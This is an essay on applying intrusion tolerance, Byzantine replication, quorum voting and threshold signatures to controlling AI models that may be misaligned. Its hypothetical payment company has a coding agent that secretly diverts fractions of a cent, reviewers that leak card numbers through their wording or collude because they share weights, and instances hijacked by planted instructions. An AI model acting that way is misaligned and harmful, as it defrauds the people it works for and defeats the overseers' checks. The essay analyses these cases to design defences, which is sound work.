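# Intrusion tolerance as a basis for deploying AI models that may be misaligned

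## What it means to assume a component is compromised

Intrusion tolerance is the branch of computer security concerned with building systems that stay secure even when an attacker already controls some of their components. It grew out of fault tolerance, the older practice of building reliable machines from parts that sometimes break. Designers use four main techniques. They run several replicas (components that do the same job) and choose the output by vote. They build the replicas differently so that one flaw is less likely to defeat them all. They restore components to a known good state on a schedule, and they split keys and authority among several holders so that nobody can act alone.

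Researchers developed these techniques for file stores, web servers and login systems. An organisation that deploys AI models is in a similar position to the owner of a server that a hacker may control. It gives the models access to code, money or customer data, but it cannot show that they are aligned, that is, that they pursue the aims their developer and users intended. Intrusion tolerance does not require proof that they are aligned. The designer works out how many components can be compromised before the whole system fails, and the answer always depends on an assumption about whether components are compromised independently or together.

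### Prevention and tolerance

Most security work tries to keep attackers out. *Organically Assured & Survivable Information Systems* (Lala, 2003), a set of slides from a research programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, divides the field into three generations. The first used access controls and cryptography to prevent intrusions. Intrusions occurred anyway, so the second added firewalls and intrusion detectors to notice them and limit the damage. The third, intrusion tolerance, deals with the attacks that get past those too.

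*Intrusion-Resilient Middleware Design and Validation* (Verissimo, Correia and colleagues) bases the case for tolerance on the premise that systems are too complex for anyone to remove every vulnerability, so some attacks will succeed. *Intrusion-Tolerant Middleware* (Veríssimo, Neves and colleagues, 2004) presents tolerance as an addition to the usual defences, which are preventing faults, removing them and forecasting how many remain. These three have fairly obvious counterparts for an AI model: training for good behaviour, retraining after someone finds bad behaviour, and testing before release. They still matter, because a design that survives one bad component out of four is little use if bad components are common.

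### From fault to failure

Engineers in this field give the words "failure", "error" and "fault" distinct technical meanings, and much of the later argument depends on these distinctions. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

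*Intrusion Tolerance* (Veríssimo, 2002) illustrates the chain from fault to error to failure with a memory chip. The fault is a cell stuck at 0. When a program writes a 1 to the cell and then reads it, the fault produces an error. If the wrong 0 reaches the user, the memory has failed. If a program stored only zeros there, the fault would stay dormant. The engineer can replace the chip, detect the bad value with a parity bit, repair it with an error-correcting code, or keep several copies of the memory and vote on what they return.

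Intrusion tolerance acts after an error occurs and before it causes a failure. Veríssimo and colleagues point out that tolerance would be unattainable by definition if any internal anomaly counted as a breach. The chain from fault to error to failure also repeats at each level of a system. When a component fails, the larger system that contains it has a fault but may still deliver correct service. A designer can therefore accept the complete loss of one server and still promise something about the service.

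If two of five voting replicas go bad, the other three outvote them, and from outside the group looks as if all five were good until a third goes bad. Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking errors in this way can conceal a gradual and eventually fatal loss of redundancy, which is why practical designs combine masking with error detection.

### Attack, vulnerability, intrusion

Paulo Veríssimo's research group at the University of Lisbon and its partners refined the start of the chain for hostile faults. In their model, an intrusion occurs only when an attack exploits a vulnerability. The vulnerability might be a program's failure to check the length of its input, and the attack an overlong message that someone sends to it. The intrusion then causes errors, which lead to a security failure if nothing intervenes.

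Veríssimo treats risk as vulnerability multiplied by threat. In an example with invented numbers, a system called Vault has a vulnerability of 0.1 but accepts anonymous requests from the whole internet, which puts its threat level at 100. A second system, Sieve, has a vulnerability of 10 but sits behind a firewall, where the threat level is 1. Both systems therefore have a risk of 10. Similarly, a well-behaved AI model that reads any web page and any incoming email may carry as much risk as a worse-behaved one in a closed environment.

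Veríssimo and colleagues also separate theft of privilege, where an intruder gains access rights that the security policy does not allow, from abuse of privilege, where someone misuses operations they are authorised to perform. For example, a bank clerk abuses privilege by using their authorised access to move a customer's money to a friend. For AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps), abuse is the more natural worry because the owner deliberately gave them their access.

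Hostile faults also invalidate the usual way of calculating reliability. If ten components each work with probability 0.99 and fail independently, all ten work with probability 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 0.90. This multiplication requires failure independence, which means that one component's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Disks that wear out come reasonably close to meeting this condition, but machines under attack don't, because someone who finds a way into one machine will try it on the next. A common-mode failure is one in which several components fail together from one cause, and Veríssimo accordingly calls human attackers the "common-mode" link.

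### Trust and trustworthiness

Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, which has little to do with the ordinary sense of thinking well of something. The acceptance may be explicit, as in a contract, or unthinking, or unwilling where no alternative exists. They measure a system's trust in a component by the extent to which the system has no means of tolerating that component's failures. By this measure, a company that lets a model change the company's code without review trusts the model completely, regardless of its written policy on AI.

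A component's trustworthiness is how well it actually has the properties that others rely on. A component can be trusted more or less than it deserves, and the dangerous case is trusting it too much. Designers respond by reducing what they have to trust. *An Architecture for an Adaptive Intrusion-Tolerant Server* describes a web server that Valdes, Almgren and colleagues built at the research institute SRI International. Ordinary commercial servers handle the requests, and small purpose-built proxies check their answers. The team spent its effort on hardening the proxies because a small program is far easier to secure than a large one. In this field, a "trusted component" is one whose failure would break the system's guarantee, whether or not it is trustworthy.

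### Byzantine faults, safety and liveness

A designer who expects some components to fail must decide what a failed component can do. The mildest common assumption, called fail-stop, is that it stops and the other components can tell. Under the much harsher Byzantine model, a failed component can do anything, including lie, stay silent or tell different parties different things. *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) covers both models. The Byzantine model takes its name from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals camped around an enemy city must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. A traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat.

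The assumption limits only the number of compromised components, which may do anything at all. In the usual notation, a system has n replicas and is designed to tolerate up to f compromised ones. Theorems on replication and voting determine how large n must be for a given f. Verissimo and colleagues concede that protocols built on this assumption are slow and complicated. They still recommend it against the most serious threats, because nobody has a good model of how a hacker will behave, and a design that assumes some behaviours won't occur gives the attacker a reason to try exactly those.

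Two properties describe what such a system should achieve. Safety means that nothing wrong is ever accepted, and liveness means that something right is eventually accepted. For Castro and Liskov, in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, whose algorithm provides both, this comes down to clients eventually receiving replies to their requests, and the replies being correct. Each property is trivial without the other. A system that refuses every request is perfectly safe, and one that grants every request is very lively. (Reliability engineers also use "safety" for the absence of catastrophic harm, and people who work on AI use it more loosely still. Here it has the narrow meaning.)

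### How the field developed

The idea goes back to at least 1985, when Joni da Silva Fraga and David Powell described a file system that would tolerate both accidents and intrusions. As Deswarte explains in *Fragmentation-Redundancy-Scattering*, the system cuts each sensitive file into fragments too small to disclose anything significant on their own, copies each fragment several times, and scatters the copies over machines in different places. An intruder on one machine finds only unrelated fragments, and if the intruder destroys them, copies survive on other machines.

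Deswarte's group extended the principle to login. Several sites, each under its own administrator, check a user separately, broadcast their decisions to one another and follow the majority. A bribed administrator can neither register an impostor on the other sites nor keep a legitimate user out. Deswarte describes the result as a trusted server made of untrusted sites, run by administrators whom nobody needs to trust individually, but adds in the conclusion that the administrators must be "non-conspiring".

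Larger programmes followed around 2000. MAFTIA (Malicious- and Accidental-Fault Tolerance for Internet Applications) was a European project that brought together four universities and research institutes, IBM's Zurich laboratory and a British defence laboratory. Deswarte and Powell (2002), in *MAFTIA's Dependability Concepts*, report that it took about 55 person-years of work and 2.5 million euros of EU money. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research it funds, the project set out to handle corrupt insiders as well as outside hackers, and it delivered protocols for secure group communication and an access-control service that tolerates intrusions. Most of the vocabulary above comes from MAFTIA or from people who worked on it.

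DARPA's programme, Organically Assured and Survivable Information Systems (OASIS), was broader and more practical. It started 39 projects, of which 25 were still active in April 2003, and one of them produced SRI's web server. Lala acknowledged that nobody could measure how secure a system was or compare the benefits of different new defences. Valdes and colleagues state that their server does not defend against insiders, a limit that is reasonable for a public website but awkward for anyone who wants to use the design for AI agents.

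### AI models as components

AI control is the practice of limiting the harm a deployed model could do if it were misaligned. It leaves open whether the model is misaligned and puts the safeguards in the system around the model.

To apply intrusion tolerance to AI models, one has to decide what counts as a component. The smallest of several candidates is an instance, which is one running copy of a model. An outsider might compromise a single instance by planting instructions in a document that it reads. The Lisbon model fits this case well, with the planted text as the attack and the AI model's readiness to follow text it reads as the vulnerability. The damage may end when the instance does, but it lasts longer if the instance can write to a memory that later instances read, or if the intruder controls a tool, such as a search service, that many instances depend on.

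The weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and if they are compromised, every instance that runs on them is affected. The developer's staff, training data or internal systems could introduce the same fault into a whole family of models. A plan that tolerates one bad instance may offer no protection against bad weights, so the claim "we tolerate one compromised component" means little unless the plan specifies whether that component is an instance, a set of weights or a developer.

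A misaligned model is hard to place in the older classifications. Avižienis and colleagues sort human-made faults into malicious and non-malicious ones by the objective of the people involved. If training gives a model an aim that nobody intended, the fault originates in an honest mistake by the developer, but the model may behave like a hostile employee. The Byzantine assumption avoids this problem because it covers any behaviour, whatever the cause.

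For example, a company might run a payment service that charges cards, issues refunds and keeps the ledger. AI agents read requests from staff and propose changes to the service's code, and other models review each proposal. A release gate, which is ordinary software, collects the reviews and decides whether the change goes live. Safety here means that no harmful change goes live, and liveness means that a sound change eventually does.

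Suppose the agents' weights contain a fault, a disposition to divert money when the opportunity is good. The fault stays dormant for months while the agents work on page layouts. Then one agent is asked to rewrite how refunds are rounded, and its version sends the leftover fractions of a cent to an outside account. From the company's point of view, the proposal in the queue is an error, and it causes a failure only if the gate releases it. The company can therefore keep its money even though the agent is compromised, provided that the reviewers do not share the fault and nobody has tampered with the gate.

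### Where a model differs from a hacked server

A hacked server was normally sound before the attack, but a misaligned model may have carried its fault since training. If so, there was never an attack in the Lisbon sense, and Veríssimo and colleagues exclude faults introduced during development from their definition of an intrusion. Restoring a server to an earlier state works because that state was good, whereas restarting a model from the same weights brings the fault back. One common form of intrusion detection compares current activity with a recorded profile of normal activity. If the fault was already there when the profile was recorded, the profile includes it. Testing before release may not help much either. Avižienis and colleagues observe that most of the design faults left in large software become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, which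 testers find very hard to reproduce.

Every copy of the model also carries the fault. Running identical machines side by side helps against physical breakdown, because hardware tends to break at different times. It doesn't help against a lasting design fault, for which Avižienis and colleagues recommend replicas with separate designs. Instances of one model do differ a little, since models usually pick their words partly at random, and two instances given the same request may write different code. This variation probably helps with occasional slips, much as restarting a program often clears a rare bug, but it can't be counted on to help against an aim that all the instances share. If the company in the example has three instances of one model review the work of a fourth, it may in effect have only one reviewer. Using models from different developers might help, but experiments are needed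 to show whether they fail independently, and the record of independently written programs gives reason for caution.

Finally, correct outputs can differ. Valdes and colleagues assume that all sound servers return the same answer to the same request, and their system treats a mismatch as a sign of trouble. This works for a news page or a product catalogue, but three honest agents asked to fix the same rounding bug will quite likely write three different patches. A voter that compared the text would find no majority and flag all three as suspect.

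The company can get around this by having the reviewers vote on whether to approve one patch, which makes their outputs comparable. But honest reviewers will sometimes disagree on matters of judgement, and then a dissenting vote doesn't identify the compromised reviewer. Alternatively, the company can run the three patches on the same transactions and compare the resulting ledgers, but this catches only misbehaviour that those transactions trigger. In both cases, some component has to decide what counts as agreement, and the company has to trust that component too.

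## Theorems on replication and voting

The number of replicas a system needs depends on what its designer can assume about the component that compares their outputs and the network that connects them. Three results cover the common cases. In each, f is the number of compromised replicas the design tolerates, and an honest replica is one that follows the protocol and computes the right answer.

| Replicas | If f = 1 | If f = 2 | What the design achieves | What it assumes |
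|---|---|---|---|---|
| f+1 | 2 | 3 | No wrong output gets through, but the system may stop | A trusted component compares the outputs |
| 2f+1 | 3 | 5 | The right output wins the vote | A trusted voter receives every honest output in time |
| 3f+1 | 4 | 7 | The replicas agree among themselves | Messages may take any length of time, but delays do not grow forever |

### How many replicas

Suppose a company runs a calculation on f+1 replicas, at most f of which are compromised, and uses the result only if all the replicas agree. At least one replica is honest, so they can never all agree on a wrong result. With two replicas, one of them compromised, the company will notice any wrong answer but can't tell which replica gave it, so it can only stop. The scheme preserves safety, but any single compromised replica can halt the service at any time.

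Adding another f replicas, for a total of 2f+1, restores liveness. If at most f are compromised, at least f+1 are honest, and their matching answers form a majority. The voter must be trusted, because a compromised voter could pass on any answer. If the voter takes the majority of the answers that have arrived after one second, an attacker can get a wrong answer accepted by slowing down the honest replicas. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, by Castro and Liskov, criticises two earlier systems for a similar weakness. An attacker could delay honest replicas until the others marked them as faulty and expelled them, which is generally easier than breaking into them.

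The third case arises when replicas keep a lasting record, such as a ledger, and no trusted component sets the order in which they process requests. Suppose an account holds $100 and two requests arrive to withdraw $100 each. A replica will grant whichever request it processes first and refuse the other, so two replicas that process the requests in different orders will have different ledgers, even though both followed their instructions. The replicas therefore have to agree on an order by exchanging messages, some of which may arrive very late.

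2f+1 replicas are too few for this task. Lecture slides from the University of Washington show why with a deliberately naive design in which a client sends its request to 2f+1 replicas and waits for f+1 identical replies. Those replies may come from f compromised replicas and one honest replica, so perhaps only one honest replica received the request. The client's next request also needs only f+1 replies, and that honest replica may not be among those that reply, so the group can process the second request as if the first had never been made.

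Castro and Liskov show that a group needs at least 3f+1 replicas to tolerate f faulty ones. Up to f of the n replicas may not reply, so the group must be able to proceed after n−f replies. But the missing replies may be from correct replicas that are merely slow, in which case f of the replies received may come from faulty ones. The remaining n−2f replies come from correct replicas and must outnumber the f faulty replies, so n−2f > f, which means n > 3f.

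The extra f replicas are the price of lying. Liskov (2010), in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, sets the result beside an older one for replicas that can only crash. There 2f+1 are enough, because every reply that arrives is true and only one of the f+1 replicas that recorded a request has to survive. (A small trusted component that hands out the order can bring the number for liars back down to 2f+1 as well.)

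A group of 3f+1 replicas decides each step by a quorum of 2f+1. The sizes of two quorums add up to 4f+2, but there are only 3f+1 replicas, so at least f+1 replicas belong to both. At most f of these are compromised, so at least one is honest. An honest replica never endorses two conflicting decisions, so two conflicting decisions can't both obtain a quorum. In a group of four (f = 1), each quorum has three members, and any two quorums share at least two members, of which at most one is compromised.

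Verissimo and colleagues give two conditions that a quorum system must meet to tolerate f faulty replicas out of n. Every two quorums must overlap in at least f+1 replicas, which protects safety. No quorum may be larger than n−f, which protects liveness by letting a quorum form without the silent replicas. Both conditions treat every set of f replicas alike, so designers who expect replicas to fail in groups have to define quorums differently.

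### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance with four replicas

Castro and Liskov's algorithm gives one replica, the primary, the job of proposing an order. The others, called backups, check its proposals. Take four replicas numbered 0 to 3, with replica 0 as primary and f = 1. In simplified form, a request passes through these steps:

1. A client sends a signed request to the primary.
2. The primary gives the request a number, say 7, and announces this to the backups.
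3. Each backup that has not already accepted a different request as number 7 tells all the others that it accepts this one. A replica counts the request as prepared once it holds the primary's announcement and matching acceptances from two backups.
4. Each replica that has reached this point sends everyone a commit message. A replica that holds three matching commit messages carries out the request, after all those with lower numbers.
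5. The replicas reply to the client, which accepts a result when two replicas have sent the same one.

If replica 3 is faulty, it can send nonsense or nothing, but replicas 0, 1 and 2 still supply the announcement, two acceptances and three commit messages. Replica 3 can also send the client a false result, but the client accepts a result only when two replicas send the same one.

A primary that sends conflicting messages is more dangerous. Suppose replica 0 is the primary, and it assigns number 7 to request A in its messages to replicas 1 and 2 but to request B in its message to replica 3. Only replica 3 accepts B, so B can't become prepared anywhere. Replicas 1 and 2 accept A, and it becomes prepared at both, but it needs a third commit message, which replica 0 may withhold. In that case the backups' timers run out and they make replica 1 the primary. Replicas become primary in a fixed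 order, so compromised replicas can't hold the role for more than f turns in a row.

Liskov describes how the handover could go wrong. Suppose replica 0 did send its commit message, but only to replica 1, which therefore carried out request A. The new primary has to find out what happened from three replicas, which may be 0, 1 and 3. Replica 0 falsely reports B. Replica 3 is honest but was told B, so it also reports B, and two of the three reports are wrong. To prevent this error, the algorithm requires a certificate, which is a set of matching signed messages from three different replicas. Replica 1 has a certificate for A and nobody can assemble one for B, so the new primary accepts A despite the two reports of B.

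If replicas 0 and 3 both lie, they can make the two honest replicas carry out different requests. Replica 0 tells replica 1 that request A is number 7 and tells replica 2 that request B is number 7. Replica 3 sends an acceptance of A to replica 1 and an acceptance of B to replica 2, and both liars follow up with matching commit messages. Replica 1 then has enough messages to carry out A, and replica 2 has enough to carry out B. Their quorums, {0, 1, 3} and {0, 2, 3}, share only the two liars. In the withdrawal example, the two honest ledgers now show different recipients for the $100. The liars can also deceive a client directly, because two matching replies are enough to convince it and they can invent both. If they instead stop responding, the remaining two replicas can never form a quorum of three.

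With four replicas, the guarantee holds if one sends false messages but not if two do. Choosing f, the number of such replicas the system is designed to tolerate, is therefore the most important judgement in the design, and the theorem provides no way to make it. Castro and Liskov assume that replicas fail independently. For this to hold against an attacker, they say, each replica should run different software on a different operating system, with its own password and administrator.

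Their replicated file server ran a standard test only 3 percent slower than an ordinary unreplicated one. The algorithm keeps the replicas consistent however many clients are compromised, but an authorised client can still write garbage to a shared file, and every honest replica will store it. In the payment company, the coding agents are the clients. If one of them submits a patch that diverts fractions of a cent, all four synchronised servers will run it. For replication to help against a misaligned agent, the company has to apply it to the judgement of whether the patch is acceptable, which is harder to replicate than a ledger.

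### The same output from the same input

All of this arithmetic counts matching answers, so it works only if honest replicas give the same answer. They must start in the same state and produce the same result for the same request. Even ordinary file servers break this rule, because they stamp each file with the time of its last change and no two clocks agree exactly. Castro and Liskov have the primary propose a time, which the backups check before accepting.

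The requirement that replicas give matching answers is hard to reconcile with the need for independent failures, because replicas that are built differently give answers that differ in harmless details. In *BASE*, Rodrigues, Castro and Liskov met both needs for a file service whose replicas ran four different operating systems (Linux, Solaris, OpenBSD and FreeBSD), each with its own file-handling code.

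The common specification covered only what a client can see, but it was strict enough to determine every answer. One system might list a directory in order of creation and another in some internal order, so the specification required alphabetical order. Each system assigned its own internal labels to files, so the specification defined a shared set. A thin layer of code around each system, called a wrapper, translated between that system's behavior and the common specification, so the voter received only translated answers.

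The new code was small, with 1,105 semicolons (a rough measure of length) compared with 17,735 in the parts of Linux that handle files. The mixed group took 4 percent longer than its slowest member, OpenBSD, would have taken alone, and almost five times as long as Linux. Linux was fast partly because it replied before it had safely stored the data. Rodrigues and colleagues expected the four systems to fail independently because vendors compete with each other, but the evaluation covered only speed and code size.

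They also acknowledge that the method stops working if the programs behave very differently. The wrappers then grow until they contain most of the service, and complicated wrappers bring new bugs.

Language models are well past that point, because a wrapper that could translate any two good patches for the rounding bug into the same form would have to understand the code better than the models do. So the company has to ask reviewers to vote on a single patch, each returning "accept" or "reject". Castro and Liskov do roughly the same with clocks, where one replica proposes a value and the others only check it.

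Their check, however, is a fixed rule that gives the same verdict at every honest replica, whereas honest code reviewers can reach different verdicts. An honest reviewer that overlooks the stray cents casts the same vote as a compromised one, so it counts toward f for that patch. Three reviewers with f = 1 will stop a harmful patch if one is compromised and the other two are right, but the patch goes live if one of those two makes a mistake. A company that counts only the reviewers that might be misaligned, and not those that might be wrong, will therefore set f too low.

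### Why a vote does not keep secrets

Voting discards wrong answers, but it doesn't stop a compromised replica from leaking data it has already seen. Suppose each replica has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, independently of the others. A single server then gives wrong answers or leaks data with a probability of 5 percent. With four replicas, the probability of wrong answers falls to 1.4 percent because they require at least two compromised replicas, while the probability of a leak rises to 18.5 percent because it requires only one. Making the replicas more varied also has a drawback here, because an intruder can look for the weakest.

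Yin, Martin and colleagues (2003), in *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services*, observe that only the ordering of requests needs 3f+1 replicas. Once the order is fixed, executing the requests takes only a majority of correct replicas. Their system therefore has one group of machines that orders encrypted requests it can't read, and a second that holds the data and executes the requests. The second group needs 2g+1 machines to tolerate g compromised ones. To survive one fault in each group, the design needs four machines for ordering but only three copies of the application and its data, which are the expensive part.

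They place a "privacy firewall" between the two groups. It is a grid of filters with h+1 rows and h+1 columns. Each filter has network connections only to the rows directly above and below it, so a reply has to pass through every row to get out. Filters let a reply through only if it carries a joint signature that at least g+1 of the data-holding replicas helped to produce. If at most h filters are compromised, at least one row is entirely uncompromised and blocks any reply without such a signature. At least one column is also entirely uncompromised, so legitimate replies still get out.

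The smallest useful version takes nine machines: four that combine ordering with filtering, two more filters and three that hold data. In a file-server test it ran about 16 percent slower than BASE. Yin and colleagues wrote only one version of the software and connected their test machines through a single shared hub, so the experiment measured the slowdown from the firewall but not its resistance to attack, which rests on the proof. They also note that some information can still leak. A compromised machine can send information out by influencing the timing and order of replies, and the ordering machines can see who sends requests, how often and how large they are.

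The firewall works because each request has exactly one correct reply, bit for bit, so a compromised replica cannot hide information in its reply. A reviewer that has seen customers' card numbers and writes free text could encode one in its choice of words, and no filter that tolerates differences in wording would catch it. An "accept" or "reject" carries at most one bit. Reducing each review to one of these two answers, which makes voting possible, therefore also limits leaks, provided that the vote is the reviewer's only output. A reviewer that also wrote explanatory comments to programmers could leak data through them, and one with access to the web could send data out directly.

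### A proposal to apply the theorems to AI

In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025), John deVadoss of the Global Blockchain Business Council and Matthias Artzt of Deutsche Bank suggest using these results directly as a safety method for AI. They report no experiments. In their design, 3f+1 AI modules receive the same input and agree on an action, if necessary by Castro and Liskov's algorithm. The modules should preferably differ in architecture, training data and vendor. Where their outputs are hard to compare, the designer reduces them to a shared set of options, such as labels or high-level commands.

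The main example is a self-driving car with five modules. Four classify an object on the road as a harmless plastic bag. The fifth classifies it as a person and votes to brake, but the majority outvotes it and the car drives on.

In the example the fifth module is wrong, because deVadoss and Artzt stipulate that the object is a bag. The car has only the votes, which would be the same if the object were a pedestrian and the other four modules had missed it. The theorems equate being outvoted with being wrong only because they assume that honest replicas always agree, and here that assumption fails by design. deVadoss and Artzt want every module to work from the same input, but they also suggest that some should rely on cameras and others on radar, so that one blinded sensor can't disable them all. Modules with different sensors can honestly disagree, and radar is useful because it sometimes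 detects what the cameras cannot.

They also propose to flag, restart or replace a module that departs from the consensus too often. This makes sense for a crashed server, but it would also remove a module that is alone in noticing a kind of danger.

deVadoss and Artzt make a smaller mistake in the arithmetic. For five modules with f = 1, they would let the action go ahead after "at least 3 (or 4)" approvals, but three is not safe if the modules have to reach agreement among themselves. Two groups of three out of five may share only one member, and that member may be the faulty one. With four approvals, any two groups share at least three members.

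Artzt and deVadoss raise several of the objections themselves. They say that one fault common to more than f modules voids the guarantee, and that modules with the same flawed objective could consistently agree on a bad decision. They also see a legal problem in sending personal data to every module, since European data protection law requires organisations to use no more of it than they need, and they recommend anonymising it first. They acknowledge that a majority rule can miss a hazard that only one specialised module detects, and suggest requiring unanimity for the most sensitive actions, which would suit their own driving example better than the rule they apply in it.

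### Majority or veto

Suppose an action goes ahead only if k of n reviewers approve it and, for now, that honest reviewers always judge correctly. Compromised reviewers can push a harmful action through only if there are at least k of them, so the system stays safe with up to k−1. They can block a sound action only if fewer than k honest reviewers remain, so the system stays live with up to n−k. These two limits always add up to n−1. With five reviewers and a majority rule, the system tolerates two compromised reviewers for safety and two for liveness. If four must approve, it tolerates three for safety and one for liveness. If all five must approve, it tolerates four for safety and none for liveness. Tolerating at least f compromised reviewers for both safety and liveness therefore requires at least 2f+1 reviewers, which is the earlier result again.

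A majority rule is thus the right choice when wrongly acting and wrongly refusing are about equally bad, but often one is worse. Driving over a person is far worse than braking for a bag, and a fraudulent patch in a payment system is usually worse than a good patch that arrives a day late. deVadoss and Artzt call quorum rules conservative because nothing happens until enough modules agree, but whether such a rule is conservative depends on what the system does by default. A car that needs a quorum to brake keeps moving until enough modules agree to stop it.

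A veto needs a safe state to fall back on. The release gate usually has one, since it can leave the old code running. But if the old code contains a security hole, a compromised reviewer could keep the hole open by rejecting every repair. Similarly, a car isn't safe if it brakes hard on a motorway whenever one module malfunctions. The usual solution is to pass contested cases to a person, which works if such cases are rare.

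The company could reduce their number by borrowing the idea of the certificate. A reviewer that objects would have to attach evidence that ordinary software can check, such as a transaction in which the patch sends money to the wrong account. The gate would replay the transaction and block the patch if the replay confirmed the claim, even if every other reviewer had approved. Unsupported objections would go to a person or count as ordinary votes. But some harm is hard to demonstrate, and a reviewer with a justified suspicion and no proof would be in the same position as the fifth module.

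Honest reviewers also make mistakes, which makes the drawbacks of a veto worse. The figures below are for three reviewers and are based on an invented error rate, with each honest reviewer misjudging one patch in ten, independently of the others. The compromised reviewer always votes for the worse outcome.

| | Two of three must approve | All three must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful patch goes live, all reviewers honest | 2.8% | 0.1% |
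| Harmful patch goes live, one reviewer compromised | 19% | 1% |
| Sound patch blocked, all reviewers honest | 2.8% | 27% |
| Sound patch blocked, one reviewer compromised | 19% | 100% |

With one compromised reviewer, the veto lets through about a twentieth as many harmful patches as the majority rule, but that reviewer can halt all releases. Even with no compromised reviewer, more than a quarter of the sound patches would need a second look.

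The advantage in the first two rows comes entirely from the honest reviewers making their mistakes independently. If they always misjudged the same patches, a harmful patch would go live 10 percent of the time under either rule, with or without a compromised reviewer. The veto would add no safety, and one compromised reviewer could still use it to stop every release.

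## Theorems on threshold keys and designs with a small trusted part

If a release gate enforces an approval rule such as "three of five reviewers must agree" by counting votes, an intruder who takes over the gate can skip the count and release any patch. Threshold cryptography instead enforces the rule through the key that authorises a release. It divides the key among n holders so that any k of them can use it together but fewer than k cannot.

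### Splitting a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. This takes 462 padlocks, because there must be a lock for every group of five that none of its members can open, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme instead gives each scientist a single number no longer than the secret.

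The scheme works because it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose any two of three holders should be able to recover the secret 5. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line 5 + 3x. The secret is the line's height at x = 0, and the holders receive its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3. Arithmetic is modulo 7, meaning only the remainder after division by 7 counts, so 8 becomes 1 and −2 becomes 5.

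| Holder (x) | 5 + 3x | Share (modulo 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 4 |
| 3 | 14 | 0 |

Holders 1 and 2 can recover the secret from their two shares. The height goes from 1 to 4 in one step, so the slope is 3. The secret is the height at x = 0, which is 1 − 3 = −2, or 5 modulo 7. Holders 1 and 3 get the same answer. Their points are two steps apart, so twice the slope is 0 − 1 = −1, which is 6 modulo 7, and the slope is again 3.

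Holder 1 alone knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 1. Every possible secret is consistent with that:

| If the secret is | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the slope must be | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The dealer chose the slope at random, so all seven secrets remain equally likely and the share reveals nothing about the secret. Shamir uses remainders because, in ordinary arithmetic, a share of 8 and a positive slope would show that the secret is below 8.

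For larger thresholds, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that takes k points to determine, and uses a prime number much larger than 7. Someone with only k−1 shares learns nothing about the secret, even with unlimited computing power.

Keeping several full copies of a key protects against loss but makes theft easier, and splitting the key helps with both. If each of five machines has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, independently of the others, five full copies leak the key with a probability of 22.6 percent. With a split in which any three of the five shares are enough, the probability is 0.12 percent, and the company can still lose two shares without losing the key. (Holders can also refresh their shares over time, so that a thief can't combine old ones with new ones.)

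### Signing without assembling the key

A digital signature is a number that only the owner of a private key can compute from a message and that anyone can check with the matching public key. In Shamir's example, a company signs its cheques this way, and each executive has a magnetic card holding a share of the private key. A device rebuilds the key from any three cards, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The device stores no secrets, but it briefly contains the whole key, so someone who had tampered with the device could keep a copy.

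Threshold signatures remove that moment. Each holder computes a partial signature from their own share, and the partial signatures combine into a full one. In a toy version, signing means multiplying the key by a number that stands for the message, modulo 7. Signing message 2 with the key 5 gives 10, which becomes 3. Holder 1 multiplies the share 1 by 2 and gets 2. Holder 2 multiplies the share 4 by 2 and gets 8, which becomes 1. The line through these two results has height 2 at position 1 and height 1 at position 2, so its height at position 0 is 3, which is the correct signature, found without anyone computing the key.

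The toy scheme is insecure because anyone can divide the signature by the message and recover the key. Threshold versions of Schnorr signatures, a widely used type, keep the same structure but hide the shares behind random values and a calculation that nobody knows how to reverse efficiently. Unlike Shamir's original scheme, they therefore depend on that calculation staying hard to reverse. A dishonest share holder can still submit a false partial signature, but the combined signature then fails the public check, so the holder can delay a signature but can't get a forged one accepted.

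The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is collecting designs of this kind. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) set out the final terms in January 2026, after NIST (2025) invited comments on a second draft in March 2025. Submitters must prove that their scheme stays secure when some holders actively cheat. Its signatures must also pass the same check as ordinary ones, so a company could adopt the scheme without changing the software that verifies signatures. The call also covers ways for the holders to generate a key jointly, which avoids relying on a dealer who sees the whole key before splitting it.

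None of this is a standard yet. Brandão and Peralta describe the aim as a body of reference material that may inform later recommendations. According to NIST, three rounds of previews drew 60 outline proposals, and teams presented the last of them in October 2026. In its call, NIST planned for complete submissions by 19 October 2026 and a first report in about 2027, but it put off confirming the deadlines until after those presentations. At least three teams propose threshold versions of ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist quantum computers. NIST plans to disallow its older, quantum-vulnerable signature standards by 2035, so a company that splits a key for one of them today should expect to replace it.

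### A release that needs three of five signatures

Suppose the payment company's servers run new code only if it carries a valid signature under a release key, and five reviewers hold shares of that key with k = 3. The gate still collects the approvals. An intruder who controls it can hold back releases, which harms liveness, but can't make the servers accept a patch that fewer than three reviewers signed. The company now has to trust the signature-checking code on each server, which is short and does the same thing for every release.

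A language model is a poor place to keep a secret number, so each share would be stored in a small signing program that produces a partial signature when its model answers "accept". Whoever controls the machine running that program controls the share, whatever the model answers. The scheme in effect has one holder if one administrator can log in to all five machines, or if all five reviewers run on the same weights.

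Some participants can hold more shares than others. Shamir suggests giving a company's president three shares, each vice-president two and other executives one. The payment company could give two shares to a human release manager and one to each of four models, and set the threshold at five. A release would then need the manager and three of the models. The four models together could not release anything without the manager, because they hold only four shares.

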